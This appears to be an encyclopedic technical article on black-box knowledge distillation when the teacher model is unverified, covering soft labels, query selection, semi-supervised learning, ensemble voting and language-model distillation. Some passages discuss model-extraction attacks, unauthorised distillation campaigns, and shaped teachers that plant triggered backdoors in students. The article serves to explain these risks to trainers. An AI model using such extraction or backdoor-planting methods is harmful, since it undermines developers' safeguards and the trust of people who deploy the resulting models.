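# Knowledge distillation from a black-box model when the teacher is unverified

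## What black-box distillation is, and what can be unverified about a teacher

Knowledge distillation is a machine learning method for training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to get a small model that behaves much like a large one but costs less to run. In that setting the same people usually own both models, but the method doesn't require this, because anyone who can send the teacher questions can collect its answers and train a student on them. With black-box access, the student's trainer can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the teacher's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour), its internal activations or its training data.

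A student trained this way learns the teacher's mistakes along with its knowledge, so it helps to distinguish the student's accuracy (agreement with the truth) from its fidelity (agreement with the teacher, even where the teacher is wrong). A student with high fidelity to an inaccurate teacher will also be inaccurate. A trainer who has only the teacher's answers can measure fidelity but not accuracy.

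### From compressed ensembles to imitated text

Early work on distillation aimed to save storage and time. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) noted that the best classifiers were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models, too large for handheld devices and too slow for very large workloads. They proposed compressing such an ensemble into a smaller, faster model. The data used for compression need no labels, because the teacher, here the ensemble, can provide them. Using a teacher's answers to supply or replace the labels of public data is called relabelling, and it is the simplest form of black-box distillation.

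Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its present name and a more general form. They also argued that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its weights, but that it is more useful to think of it as a mapping from inputs to outputs. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) similarly says that both a network's weights and the probabilities it produces encode knowledge. Black-box distillation depends on this idea, because if a model's outputs reveal its knowledge, someone who sees only those outputs can take much of it.

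Their first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and his co-authors then removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set after they raised a single parameter that governed how readily it answered "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. A teacher's labels can therefore teach a student about things that none of its examples show, which is useful when the teacher is good but a risk when nobody knows whether it is.

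Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, extended the method to machine translation, where the output is a sentence. A translation model writes one word at a time and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary at each position. One option is to have the student match those probabilities position by position. Applied to today's language models, which write in tokens (words or pieces of words), this is logit distillation. Kim and Rush's other option was to have the student match the teacher's probabilities over whole sentences. The number of possible sentences is far too large to sum over, so they put a single sentence in place of the full distribution. The procedure has three steps:

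1. Train a teacher.
2. Have it translate every sentence in the training set, using a search for its most probable translation.
3. Train the student on those translations as if they were the correct ones.

This is sequence distillation, which trains a student on text the teacher has generated. It beat the word-by-word version on English to German and roughly equalled it on Thai to English, even though the approximation looks crude. The chosen sentence held on average only 1.3 per cent of the teacher's probability for the German–English pair and 2.3 per cent for Thai–English. Kim and Rush owned their teacher, but the third step needs only the teacher's text.

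### What a soft label carries

A hard label is the teacher's single answer, and a soft label is its probability for every possible answer. To see what separates them, it helps to have the formula. A classifier computes a raw score, the logit, for each class. Write $v_i$ for the teacher's logit for class $i$. The teacher's probabilities are then

$$q_i(T) = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}$$

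where $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ these are the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher $T$ flattens them. The student has its own logits $z_i$, which give probabilities $p_i(T)$ by the same formula. Training lowers the distillation loss

$$L = \alpha\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i q_i(T)\,\log p_i(T)\Big) + (1-\alpha)\big(-\log p_y(1)\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is a cross-entropy, and it is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second is ordinary training on the correct answer. The factor $T^2$ is there because the gradients from the first term shrink as $1/T^2$, so that without it every change of temperature would also change the balance. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the correct answers than on the teacher's probabilities.

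Only the second term of this loss uses correct labels. A trainer without them has to drop that term, and the loss is then lowest for a student that copies the teacher's mistakes too.

For an example, take three classes that Hinton and his co-authors mention. A photograph of a BMW has a very small chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of passing for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's logits are 10, 4 and −2 (the numbers are made up for illustration):

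| Class | Hard label | Soft label, $T = 1$ | Soft label, $T = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 1 | 0.9975 | 0.786 |
| Garbage truck | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.175 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.000006 | 0.039 |

One student, A, has exactly the teacher's logits. Another, B, has the same logits with the values for truck and carrot swapped, so it rates the car as more like a carrot than a truck. Under the hard label, both have a loss of 0.0025, so training favors neither. Under the soft label at $T = 1$, the cross-entropy is 0.017 for A and 0.032 for B, a slight difference. Raising the temperature to $T = 4$ gives 0.62 and 0.83, a difference large enough to steer training.

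As $T$ grows very large, the gradient for each logit approaches a constant multiple of $z_i - v_i$, provided both sets of logits average zero. The student is then fitting the teacher's logits directly. Buciluǎ's co-author Caruana and his collaborators had already done this by minimising the squared difference between logits, so their method is a special case of distillation. However, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best on MNIST for a student with only 30 units per layer, probably because very negative logits are noisy and a small student does better to ignore them.

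Sequence distillation is at the other end of the temperature scale. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes it as the case where $T$ approaches 0 over whole sentences, so that all the probability falls on one of them. A generated text is therefore a hard label for a whole sequence.

A trainer who receives only hard labels can sometimes recover part of the soft label. If the teacher draws its answers at random according to its probabilities, the trainer can repeat the question and count the answers. In the example above, "garbage truck" would turn up about once in 400 tries and "carrot" about once in 160,000. Estimating withheld probabilities can therefore take so many queries that, in practice, withholding them may be nearly as effective as making them impossible to recover.

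### What commercial interfaces return

Every commercial language model returns text, so a customer who asks for a label gets it as text. Probabilities are less consistently available. The reference for OpenAI's chat interface lists an option that returns the log probability of each token in the answer. Bump.sh's *Create chat completion*, a third-party copy of that specification, also lists a setting that returns up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. That is enough for a complete soft label in a three-way classification where each class is a single token, but for running text it gives only part of the distribution, because a vocabulary has many thousands of tokens.

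Whether the option works depends on the model. In the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* on OpenAI's user forum, a user posted a working request for 20 alternatives from GPT-4.1 nano, a small, older model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another user quoted the GPT-5 series' usual error, that log probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models. These are customers' reports and may go out of date quickly.

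Reasoning models write a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps before the final answer, which may be more useful than the answer for training a student. The large vendors withhold this trace. OpenAI states in its guide to reasoning models, which covers GPT-6.2, that it does not expose raw reasoning tokens and provides a summary only on request. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for the Claude models, no setting returns the raw trace. Customers can get a summary, but recent models omit it by default. By contrast, OpenAI's open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give access to the full trace, according to the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

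In late 2026, a typical black-box trainer works from the teacher's final text, perhaps with summaries of its reasoning, and gets truncated soft labels at best.

### Four questions about a teacher

A teacher is unverified when the student's trainer has been unable to establish its identity, accuracy, constancy or purpose. Because the term describes what the trainer knows, a sound model can be unverified, and one trainer may have verified a model that another has not.

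*Identity* is the question of which model produces the answers. The customer names a model in the request, but the reply comes from whatever model the server runs. Even an honest vendor may use more than one. Anthropic, for example, discloses that it uses a different model from the one the customer selected to write summaries of reasoning. A student trained on both the summaries and the answers therefore has two teachers, only one of which the customer chose.

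*Accuracy* is how often the teacher is right on the kind of input the trainer cares about. It is the easiest of the four to verify from outputs alone, because the trainer can test the teacher on a trusted check set, a small set of examples whose correct answers are known independently of the teacher. The trainer can do this without knowing which model the teacher is.

It does depend on *constancy*, which is whether the teacher behaves the same over time and for every user. If a trainer runs the check set on Monday and collects training data for the next month, Monday's result applies to the whole month only if nothing behind the interface changed. Model names help somewhat. OpenAI's documentation lists both "gpt-5.5" and "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". The dated name points to a particular version, while the undated one could in principle be switched to a newer version, but the customer has to take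 the provider's word in both cases.

*Purpose* is whether someone deliberately altered the teacher's training or outputs to affect models trained on those outputs. A teacher altered in this way is called a shaped teacher. The aim may be defensive, as in anti-distillation, which covers any change meant to make the outputs poor training data. It may also be hostile, such as planting a backdoor in the student, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A student can also pick up a teacher's trait from data that never mention it. This effect, called subliminal learning, can happen without anyone intending it.

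Purpose is the hardest of the four to determine from a teacher's answers, because a shaped teacher's answers may all be correct. Some measures against imitators are public. For example, OpenAI removes stored reasoning from a conversation when the customer switches to another model family, and lists this among its safeguards against distillation, so the trainer knows what is missing and why. The difficulty arises when the trainer cannot tell whether someone has changed the text they receive.

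### Three hard cases

"Black-box" and "unverified" are easy to run together, and some awkward cases show why they should stay apart.

| Teacher | Weights | Identity | Accuracy | Constancy | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model of unknown training | Visible | Known as a file | Measurable | Known | Unknown |
| Company's own older model behind an interface | Not visible to the student's team | Known | Known | Known | Known |
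| Reseller's endpoint | Not visible | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The first example is an open-weight model that an anonymous account has uploaded without documentation. Access to this teacher is not black-box. The trainer can run it on their own machines, so it stays the same from day to day and for every user, and they can test it as much as they like. But the weights contain no record of the training data or of what the maker intended, so the teacher's purpose is still unverified.

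In the second case, the reverse of the first, a team distils its company's previous model and, for convenience, reaches it only through an internal interface. The team has black-box access to a teacher that the company knows well, assuming the company measured the model's accuracy and kept its training and deployment records. But if that model itself learned from an outside model's text, the company may know it less well, because the question of purpose then applies to the outside model too.

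When a trainer uses a reseller, a third party that sells access to other developers' models, all four questions are open at the start. The trainer can measure the teacher's accuracy, but unless the teacher stays the same, the result applies only to the queries already sent.

### With permission and without it

*Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, defines authorised distillation as distillation within one company or under a permissive licence. Unauthorised distillation lacks that permission and breaches terms such as the ban on training other models on Claude's outputs, which Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* cites. It often relies on covert or indirect access, sometimes in very large campaigns.

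The Frontier Model Forum is worried about the public, because a copied model may have the original's capabilities without its safeguards. The student's trainer faces a separate risk, even with permission to use the teacher's outputs. A licence specifies how the trainer may use those outputs, but not how often they are wrong, and a developer who has planted a backdoor can still release the model under a permissive licence.

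A trainer without the provider's permission is probably worse off than one with it. They can hardly ask the provider which model version produced an answer, they may have to buy access through resellers, and the provider has a motive to alter what they receive. These differences affect how likely each failure is. Once the answers are in the training set, the distillation loss is the same for both trainers, so a wrong or altered answer shifts the student in the same direction.

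## Labelling public data with a teacher's answers

Relabelling starts from inputs that anyone can collect, such as photographs from the web or sentences from an encyclopedia. A trainer who has to pay for each query would go through five steps:

1. Collect a large pool of unlabelled public data.
2. Choose which items to send to the teacher.
3. Record the teacher's answer to each one.
4. Train the student on the pairs of item and answer.
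5. Make use of the items never sent, usually by having the student guess their labels.

Only step 3 uses the teacher. Most research is on the other steps and aims to train a better student from fewer answers. Using fewer answers saves money, but it gives each answer from an unverified teacher more influence on the student.

Much of the evidence comes from work on model extraction, which treats this kind of copying as an attack on the teacher's owner. Experiments before 2025 used small classifiers, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the procedure has changed little.

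### Choosing what to send

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, worked out the first four steps for a teacher that returns only hard labels. With their largest budget, 30,000 queries, the trainer sends the teacher 6,000 random items and keeps the answers as a validation set. Another 3,000 random items provide the first training data. The trained student then predicts labels for the rest of the pool, and a selection rule uses those predictions to pick the next 2,100 items to send. Ten rounds of training and selecting use up the budget, and the student then trains a final time on everything collected.

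The teacher also supplies the validation answers, so a trainer who keeps the version of the student that scores best on them is selecting for fidelity to the teacher.

This kind of selection, in which a model's own predictions decide which items to label next, is called active learning. Pal and colleagues compared several rules. One picks the items the student is least certain about, measured by the entropy $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ of its predicted probabilities $p_j$. The K-center rule picks items whose predicted probabilities lie farthest from those of anything already labelled, which favours variety. An adversarial rule picks images for which a very small change would flip the student's answer, since these lie near the boundary between two classes. The last rule combines the previous two by shortlisting images near a boundary and then choosing a varied subset.

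For images, the pool was 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The teachers did quite different jobs, such as reading digits or recognising road signs. The percentages show how often the student agreed with the teacher on test images from the teacher's own task:

| Teacher's task | Random noise, 100,000 queries | Random photographs, 30,000 | Best selection rule, 30,000 | Whole pool, 100,000 |
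|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | about 20 | 97.36 | 98.18 | 98.81 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 17.55 | 71.57 | 83.38 | 84.17 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | about 10.6 | 76.82 | 78.36 | 81.57 |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 45.53 | 83.84 | 86.71 | 91.42 |

Pal and colleagues summarise this as a 4.70-fold improvement over noise. For text, with Wikipedia sentences as the pool, the figure is 2.11. Both figures are averages of ratios, and they make active learning look more effective than it was. On CIFAR-10 the ratio is above 7 mostly because students trained on noise did little better than guessing among ten classes. Photographs picked at random would already give an average of about 4.5 on the image tasks, so most of the gain came from sending real images instead of noise. Careful selection did help a lot with clothing images and with one text task, sorting questions by type,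 where it raised agreement from 60.4 to 71.8 per cent.

Noise works poorly as training data because the teacher gives nearly all of it the same few labels. The digit teacher mostly answered "6", and the CIFAR-10 teacher mostly answered "frog". A student can't learn the other classes if they hardly ever appear among the labels.

Later work seems to weaken the case for selection further. *Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested the uncertainty and K-center rules on four other teachers, with 30,000 queries from a pool of 1.2 million ImageNet images. Random choice gave a more accurate student than either rule on three of the four. The paper's own method, which trains five different students and sends the teacher the items on which they disagree, did better than random choice in most cases. A single student trained on few answers is probably a poor guide to which items to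 send next.

In *Marich*, Karmakar and Basu (2023) apply three filters in turn to choose queries, selecting for uncertainty, then variety, then disagreement between student and teacher. They report students with roughly 60 to 95 per cent of the teacher's accuracy after about 1,000 to 8,500 queries. Given such a wide range, a trainer can't assume a few thousand queries will be enough.

The form of the teacher's answers mattered more than any of the selection rules. When Pal and colleagues let the image teachers return full soft labels, 10,000 queries gave about the same agreement as 30,000 queries with hard labels (77.29 and 78.36 per cent, respectively, on CIFAR-10).

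### Using the items never sent

After the last query, most of the pool is still unlabelled. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It relies largely on consistency under augmentation. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when flipped or shifted slightly, so the student should give the same answer to both versions. The trainer can enforce this without knowing the right answer.

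Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *MixMatch*, combined this with guessed labels. For each unlabelled image, their algorithm

1. makes two randomly altered copies,
2. averages the student's predicted probabilities for the copies,
3. sharpens the average, which pushes it towards its most likely class, and
4. uses the result as the image's label for that training step.

Sharpening raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. MixMatch sets $T = 0.5$, which squares each probability before rescaling. An average prediction of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three classes becomes a guessed label of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The algorithm then blends random pairs of images, along with their labels, so that the student also trains on points between examples. For the guessed labels, it uses squared error instead of cross-entropy because squared error has an upper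 limit, so a badly wrong guess does less damage.

A year later, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, replaced most of this with a confidence threshold. The student first sees a weakly altered copy of an image, flipped or shifted. If it gives some class a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes a hard label, and the student has to predict it from a heavily distorted copy of the same image. If no class reaches 0.95, the image contributes nothing at that step. In symbols, the loss on $N$ unlabelled images $u_b$ is

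$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\max q_b \ge 0.95\big)\, H\big(\hat q_b,\; p(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

where $q_b$ is the prediction for the weakly altered copy, $\hat q_b$ is its most likely class, $\mathcal{A}$ is the heavy distortion and $H$ is the cross-entropy. The ordinary loss on labelled images is added to this. Few images pass the threshold early in training and more do later, so the student starts with the easy ones.

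In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with 250 correct labels, FixMatch had an error rate of about 5 per cent and MixMatch had 11 per cent. With only 40 labels, four for each class, FixMatch's error rate was 11.39 per cent.

In both algorithms, the student makes the guesses. The threshold tests the student's confidence, which can be high even for a wrong guess if the student has learned a consistent mistake from its teacher. If there are 250 answers for a pool of 50,000 images, there is one answer for every 200 images, and a wrong answer can spread to many of them.

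### Accuracy and fidelity in the experiments

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues found in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) that semi-supervised learning works just as well when the few labels come from a teacher. They treated accuracy and fidelity as separate goals. Someone who wants a useful model would aim for accuracy, while fidelity matters more to someone who wants to study the teacher, for instance to find inputs that fool it.

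Jagielski and colleagues' largest experiment used a teacher trained on a billion Instagram images, which classified 84.2 per cent of ImageNet's test images correctly. The student was trained on a tenth of ImageNet's training images, about 130,000, with the teacher's probabilities as labels. For the rest, they used a rotation loss, turning each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and training the student to identify the angle. This task needs no labels but requires recognising something of what the image shows. The student learned more from this teacher's answers than from ImageNet's own labels. The best student reached 64.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.5 per cent for the same method with ImageNet's labels and 61.2 per cent for those labels without the rotation loss.

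They then tried MixMatch on two smaller tasks, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. Each cell gives accuracy, then fidelity, in per cent:

| Task and method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, answered images only | 79.25 / 79.48 | 89.47 / 89.87 | 94.25 / 94.71 | 97.36 |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 95.82 / 96.38 | 96.87 / 97.45 | 97.07 / 97.61 | 97.36 |
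| CIFAR-10, answered images only | 53.35 / 53.61 | 73.47 / 73.96 | 86.51 / 87.37 | 95.75 |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 87.98 / 88.79 | 90.63 / 91.39 | 93.29 / 93.99 | 95.75 |

On both tasks, 250 queries with MixMatch beat 4,000 without it. But the conditions were very favourable, because the pool consisted of the teacher's own training images with the labels removed, and an outsider would rarely have those images.

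Fidelity is a little higher than accuracy in every cell, which gives a rough idea of how many mistakes the two models share. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 queries and MixMatch, the teacher is wrong on 4.25 per cent of the test images. An image can raise fidelity above accuracy only if both models give the same wrong answer. The difference is 0.70 points, so the student must repeat at least a sixth of the teacher's mistakes. The same figures allow for at most 58 per cent. (They are medians over several versions of the student, so both limits are approximate.)

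Some of these shared mistakes probably don't come from copying. On the full ImageNet training set, the larger student trained on the dataset's own labels, without seeing the teacher's answers, agreed with the teacher 1.4 points more often than with the truth, counting a match if the answer was among the student's top five. Training on the teacher's answers raised the difference only to 2.0 points. Some images are hard, and different models get them wrong in the same way. Shared errors alone therefore don't show that the student learned them from the teacher.

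Fidelity is also limited. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies on Fashion-MNIST with the same data and settings but different random starting points. Agreement on ordinary test images was about 93.4 per cent, and fixing all the random choices they controlled raised it only to 93.7 per cent. On images of pure noise, agreement was about 60 per cent with the random choices left free. Training on a teacher's answers therefore produces a student that behaves much like the teacher on familiar inputs but can differ considerably on others.

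### When the public data is unlike the teacher's

A teacher that sorts images into ten classes has to pick one of the ten for any image, even a photograph of a teapot that fits none of them. Such a label is neither right nor wrong, but it gives the student some information about the teacher's decision boundaries. This is how Pal and colleagues could use ImageNet photographs to train a student to recognize digits.

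The mismatch seems to do more harm in the semi-supervised step. After training on 27,000 queries, Jindal and colleagues applied a strict variant of FixMatch to the ImageNet images they had not sent. They used an image only if all five students gave it the same label with at least 90 per cent confidence and at most one changed its answer when the image was flipped. Across two versions of their method and four teachers, this extra training raised accuracy five times and lowered it three times, with changes between −2.5 and +2.0 points. In Jagielski and colleagues' work, MixMatch raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 35 points at 250 queries. The difference is partly because students trained on 27,000 answers have much less room to improve than those trained on 250. But the mismatch may also contribute, because when an image belongs to none of the classes, the label the students guess is wrong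 even if they are confident.

Another drawback of unfamiliar data is that nobody can check an unverified teacher's answers on it. If the teacher calls a teapot a frog, no correct label exists to compare that answer with. The trusted check set therefore has to come from the task the student will do, even when the training data doesn't.

Public text is easier to label when the teacher is a general-purpose language model, because the trainer can list the categories in the prompt, including one for "none of these", and ask about almost any text. The main remaining concern is whether the public text resembles the text the student will process in use.

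### Making up the data

Sometimes the trainer has no suitable data, for instance because the teacher was trained on private medical images. Data-free distillation replaces the public pool with synthetic inputs. Older methods often trained a second network to generate these inputs, adjusting it according to the teacher's answers. According to Karmakar and Basu, this typically takes almost a million queries before the generated images begin to look sensible.

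Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, need only the teacher's top answer. They first make images from noise at several scales. For a 32-by-32 image, they draw random colour grids of 1 by 1, 2 by 2 and so on up to 32 by 32, enlarge them all to the same size and blend them with random weights. The blended images have both large patches and fine grain, as real photographs do. They then rotate, warp and crop these images, and paste pieces of one into another along irregular, blob-like outlines.

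The teacher labels the images, and a first student, the "primer", trains on those labels. The primer's internal activations are visible, unlike the teacher's, so Vo and colleagues can use them to adjust the images until each is easier to tell from the others. The primer also produces probabilities, so its raw scores can stand in for the soft labels that the teacher does not provide. The final student trains on these scores together with the teacher's hard labels. The scores are the primer's estimates and may be wrong about how the teacher ranks the classes other than its top choice.

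On CIFAR-10, plain noise gave a student with 13.99 per cent accuracy and the full method one with 83.41. The blended noise accounted for 59 of those 69 points, so getting the coarse and fine structure of the images right did most of the work. The following results, all for CIFAR-10, show what different kinds of input have achieved:

| What the trainer sends | Images labelled by the teacher | Student's accuracy | Teacher's accuracy |
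|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own training images, with MixMatch (Jagielski and colleagues) | 4,000 | 93.29 | 95.75 |
| ImageNet photographs, five students voting (Jindal and colleagues) | 30,000 | 83.06 | 92.18 |
| Synthetic images (Vo and colleagues) | 50,000 | 83.41 | 95.21 |
| Plain noise (Vo and colleagues) | 50,000 | 13.99 | 95.21 |

The networks differ between studies, and the students in the second row had already trained on ImageNet, so small differences mean little. Large differences are informative, such as 4,000 images from the right domain doing better than 50,000 synthetic ones.

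Students trained on synthetic data still fall well short of their teachers on harder tasks. Vo and colleagues' student scored 52.85 per cent on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, against the teacher's 78.36. With 200 classes it scored 28.03 against 66.08, slightly worse than an earlier method. On the four medical tasks, the gap ranged from almost none on breast images (77.95 against 79.49) to a large one on blood cells (73.98 against 98.19).

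The choice of student matters too. A much smaller network of an older design reached only 32 per cent on CIFAR-10 with the same method. A trainer who doesn't know what kind of model the teacher is may not know how large the student has to be, and could blame poor results on the teacher when the student is too small.

### Letting many teachers vote

All of these methods rely on one teacher. With several, the trainer can let them vote, and a method designed for privacy shows how much protection this gives. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, wanted to train a student on sensitive records, such as medical histories, without revealing anyone's record. Their method, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), divides the records into separate parts and trains one teacher on each. The teachers vote on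 unlabelled public data, and the student sees only the winning label. If $n_j(x)$ is the number of teachers that choose class $j$ for input $x$, that label is

$$f(x) = \arg\max_j \big\{\, n_j(x) + \mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma) \,\big\}$$

where $\mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma)$ is random noise, drawn separately for each class, that gets larger as $\gamma$ gets smaller.

Suppose 250 teachers classify a handwritten digit, and 140 vote for 7, 100 for 1 and 10 for 9. Ignoring the noise, the label is 7. If one of the teachers that voted for 7 is corrupted and votes for 1 instead, the count for 7 falls to 139 and the count for 1 rises to 101, so the label is still 7. A single teacher can't change any count by more than one, because it has only one vote.

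One vote can change the label only when the result is close. If the counts are 121 for 7 and 120 for 1, a teacher switching from 7 to 1 makes 1 the winner. If the counts are 121 and 119, the switch produces a tie, and the label depends on how the trainer breaks ties. In general, $m$ bad teachers can reduce the winner's lead by at most $2m$ votes, so the label is safe whenever the lead is larger than that. In the experiments by Papernot and colleagues, the average lead was more than 60 per cent of the teachers. With 250 teachers, 60 per cent is a lead of 150 votes, and overturning it would take 76 bad teachers. The vote on an individual image can be much closer than the average.

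The noise protects privacy. Without it, the label in a close vote could reveal what one teacher had learned from its records. The noise also reduces accuracy somewhat. Papernot and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.05$, and by a formula in their paper, a runner-up 150 votes behind would win about 0.13 per cent of the time, and one 40 votes behind about 14 per cent of the time. A trainer who is concerned only about bad teachers can leave the noise out.

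On MNIST, the 250 teachers averaged about 84 per cent accuracy. Their noisy vote was 93.18 per cent accurate, and a student trained on just 100 of these labels, along with thousands of unlabelled images, reached 98.00 per cent. On SVHN, the vote was 87.79 per cent accurate, and the student reached 90.66 per cent with 1,000 labels but only 82.72 per cent with 500. A student can be more accurate than its labels because the unlabelled images help it correct scattered mistakes, but it would have much more trouble with systematic ones.

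*Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, a follow-up from 2018, added a rule for discarding items with close votes. It reports that strong agreement among the teachers reduces the privacy loss and makes the label more likely to be correct, so discarding contested items improves both. The rule also suits a trainer with unverified teachers, since contested items are the ones whose labels a few bad teachers could change.

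PATE's guarantee depends on knowing that each teacher has only one vote. Papernot and colleagues knew this because they had trained all 250 teachers themselves, on separate data. But if a trainer buys answers from five services and the vote splits three to two, one bad teacher is enough to change the label. Two of the services may also be reselling the same model, or two different models may have learned from the same third one, and then a single bad source has two votes.

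## Training a language model on another model's text

While an image classifier's answer is a single label, a language model's answer can run to thousands of tokens. The model chooses each token based on those before it, so one answer contains many training examples. Unlike an image classifier, the student also has to continue from its own output after training, but it was trained only to continue the teacher's text.

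### Sequence distillation, token by token

Suppose a trainer sends the prompt $x$ and the teacher replies with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$. At position $t$ the student receives the prompt and the teacher's first $t-1$ tokens, together written $c_t$, and computes a probability $\pi(a \mid c_t)$ for every token $a$ in its vocabulary. Training lowers

$$\ell = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid c_t)$$

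Suppose the teacher wrote "The total is 12", and the student, given "The total is", gives "12" a probability of 0.2. That position adds 1.61 to the loss, and the update makes "12" more likely. At the next position, the student again predicts from the teacher's text, even if it would have written "15".

Logit distillation replaces each term $-\log \pi(y_t \mid c_t)$ with $-\sum_a q(a \mid c_t)\log \pi(a \mid c_t)$, where $q(a \mid c_t)$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$. If the teacher samples its tokens from $q$, the expected value of the original term equals this sum, so a generated text gives a noisy estimate of the hidden probabilities, and estimating them accurately takes many texts. This doesn't hold if the provider lowers the temperature, or for Kim and Rush's translation method, which searches for the most likely sentence instead of sampling one.

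Trainers mostly use sequence distillation because commercial interfaces return little besides text. Another reason is that it doesn't require the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, since the student's tokenizer splits the teacher's text into its own tokens. The formula for logit distillation in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) sums over a shared vocabulary, but models from different developers usually split text into tokens differently.

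### When the student writes for itself

Song and Zheng use "state" for the prompt plus everything written so far. In sequence distillation, every state in training comes from the teacher. If the student makes an arithmetic mistake in the second line of a solution, it is in a state that the teacher's solution never passed through, and its training contains no example of how to continue.

A worst-case calculation shows why length matters. Suppose that at each position, while its text still resembles the teacher's, the student goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and that after one mistake every later token is wrong too. A mistake at position $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens then spoils $T-t+1$ of them, so the expected number of bad tokens is at most

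$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

If a student has a probability $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ of making a mistake at each token and never recovers from one, it produces on average about 0.5 bad tokens in a text of 100 tokens and about 50, a hundred times as many, in a text of 1,000. A student that always recovered at once would produce 0.01 and 0.1. Real models recover from some of their mistakes, so they fall between the two, but the risk is still greater for reasoning traces than for short answers because the traces are longer.

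On-policy distillation moves the training to the student's own text:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and gives its own next-token probabilities at every position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

The trainer also has to decide how to measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Forward KL divergence is $\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}$, and reverse KL divergence is $\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$. Both are zero when student and teacher agree, but a student too small to match the teacher gets different advice from each. Take a made-up teacher that splits 99 per cent of its probability evenly between two good continuations and gives a bad one 1 per cent:

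| Student | Good 1 | Bad | Good 2 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Settles on one good continuation | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the first student, which covers everything the teacher might write but produces the bad continuation a third of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the second, which covers only half of the teacher's range but rarely writes anything to which the teacher assigns low probability.

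On-policy training also depends on how well the teacher can continue from the student's mistakes. Song and Zheng point out that even a capable teacher can be misleading when it has to do this. A trainer who has tested an unverified teacher on complete questions therefore knows how good the teacher's own answers are, but knows much less about how well it guides a student that has already made a mistake.

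### Replacing the probabilities with a judge

Step 2 requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. If a commercial interface returns log probabilities at all, they are for the teacher's own answer, so a black-box trainer needs another training signal.

The teacher can act as a judge. The student writes several answers to the same prompt, the teacher grades them, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the higher-graded answers more likely. If the grades are 8, 5, 4 and 3, the average is 5, so training encourages the first answer and discourages the last two. The teacher doesn't have to reveal probabilities or write an answer of its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the Chinese developer DeepSeek using Claude this way, with prompts that asked it to grade work against a rubric.

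Another option is to train a discriminator, a separate model that learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Their discriminator gives each answer a score $D$, and its training lowers

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(x, y^{\text{teacher}}) - D(x, y^{\text{student}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the teacher's answer scores well above the student's. The student, meanwhile, trains to raise its own score. As the student's answers become more like the teacher's, the discriminator has to find subtler differences, and the student then trains on those.

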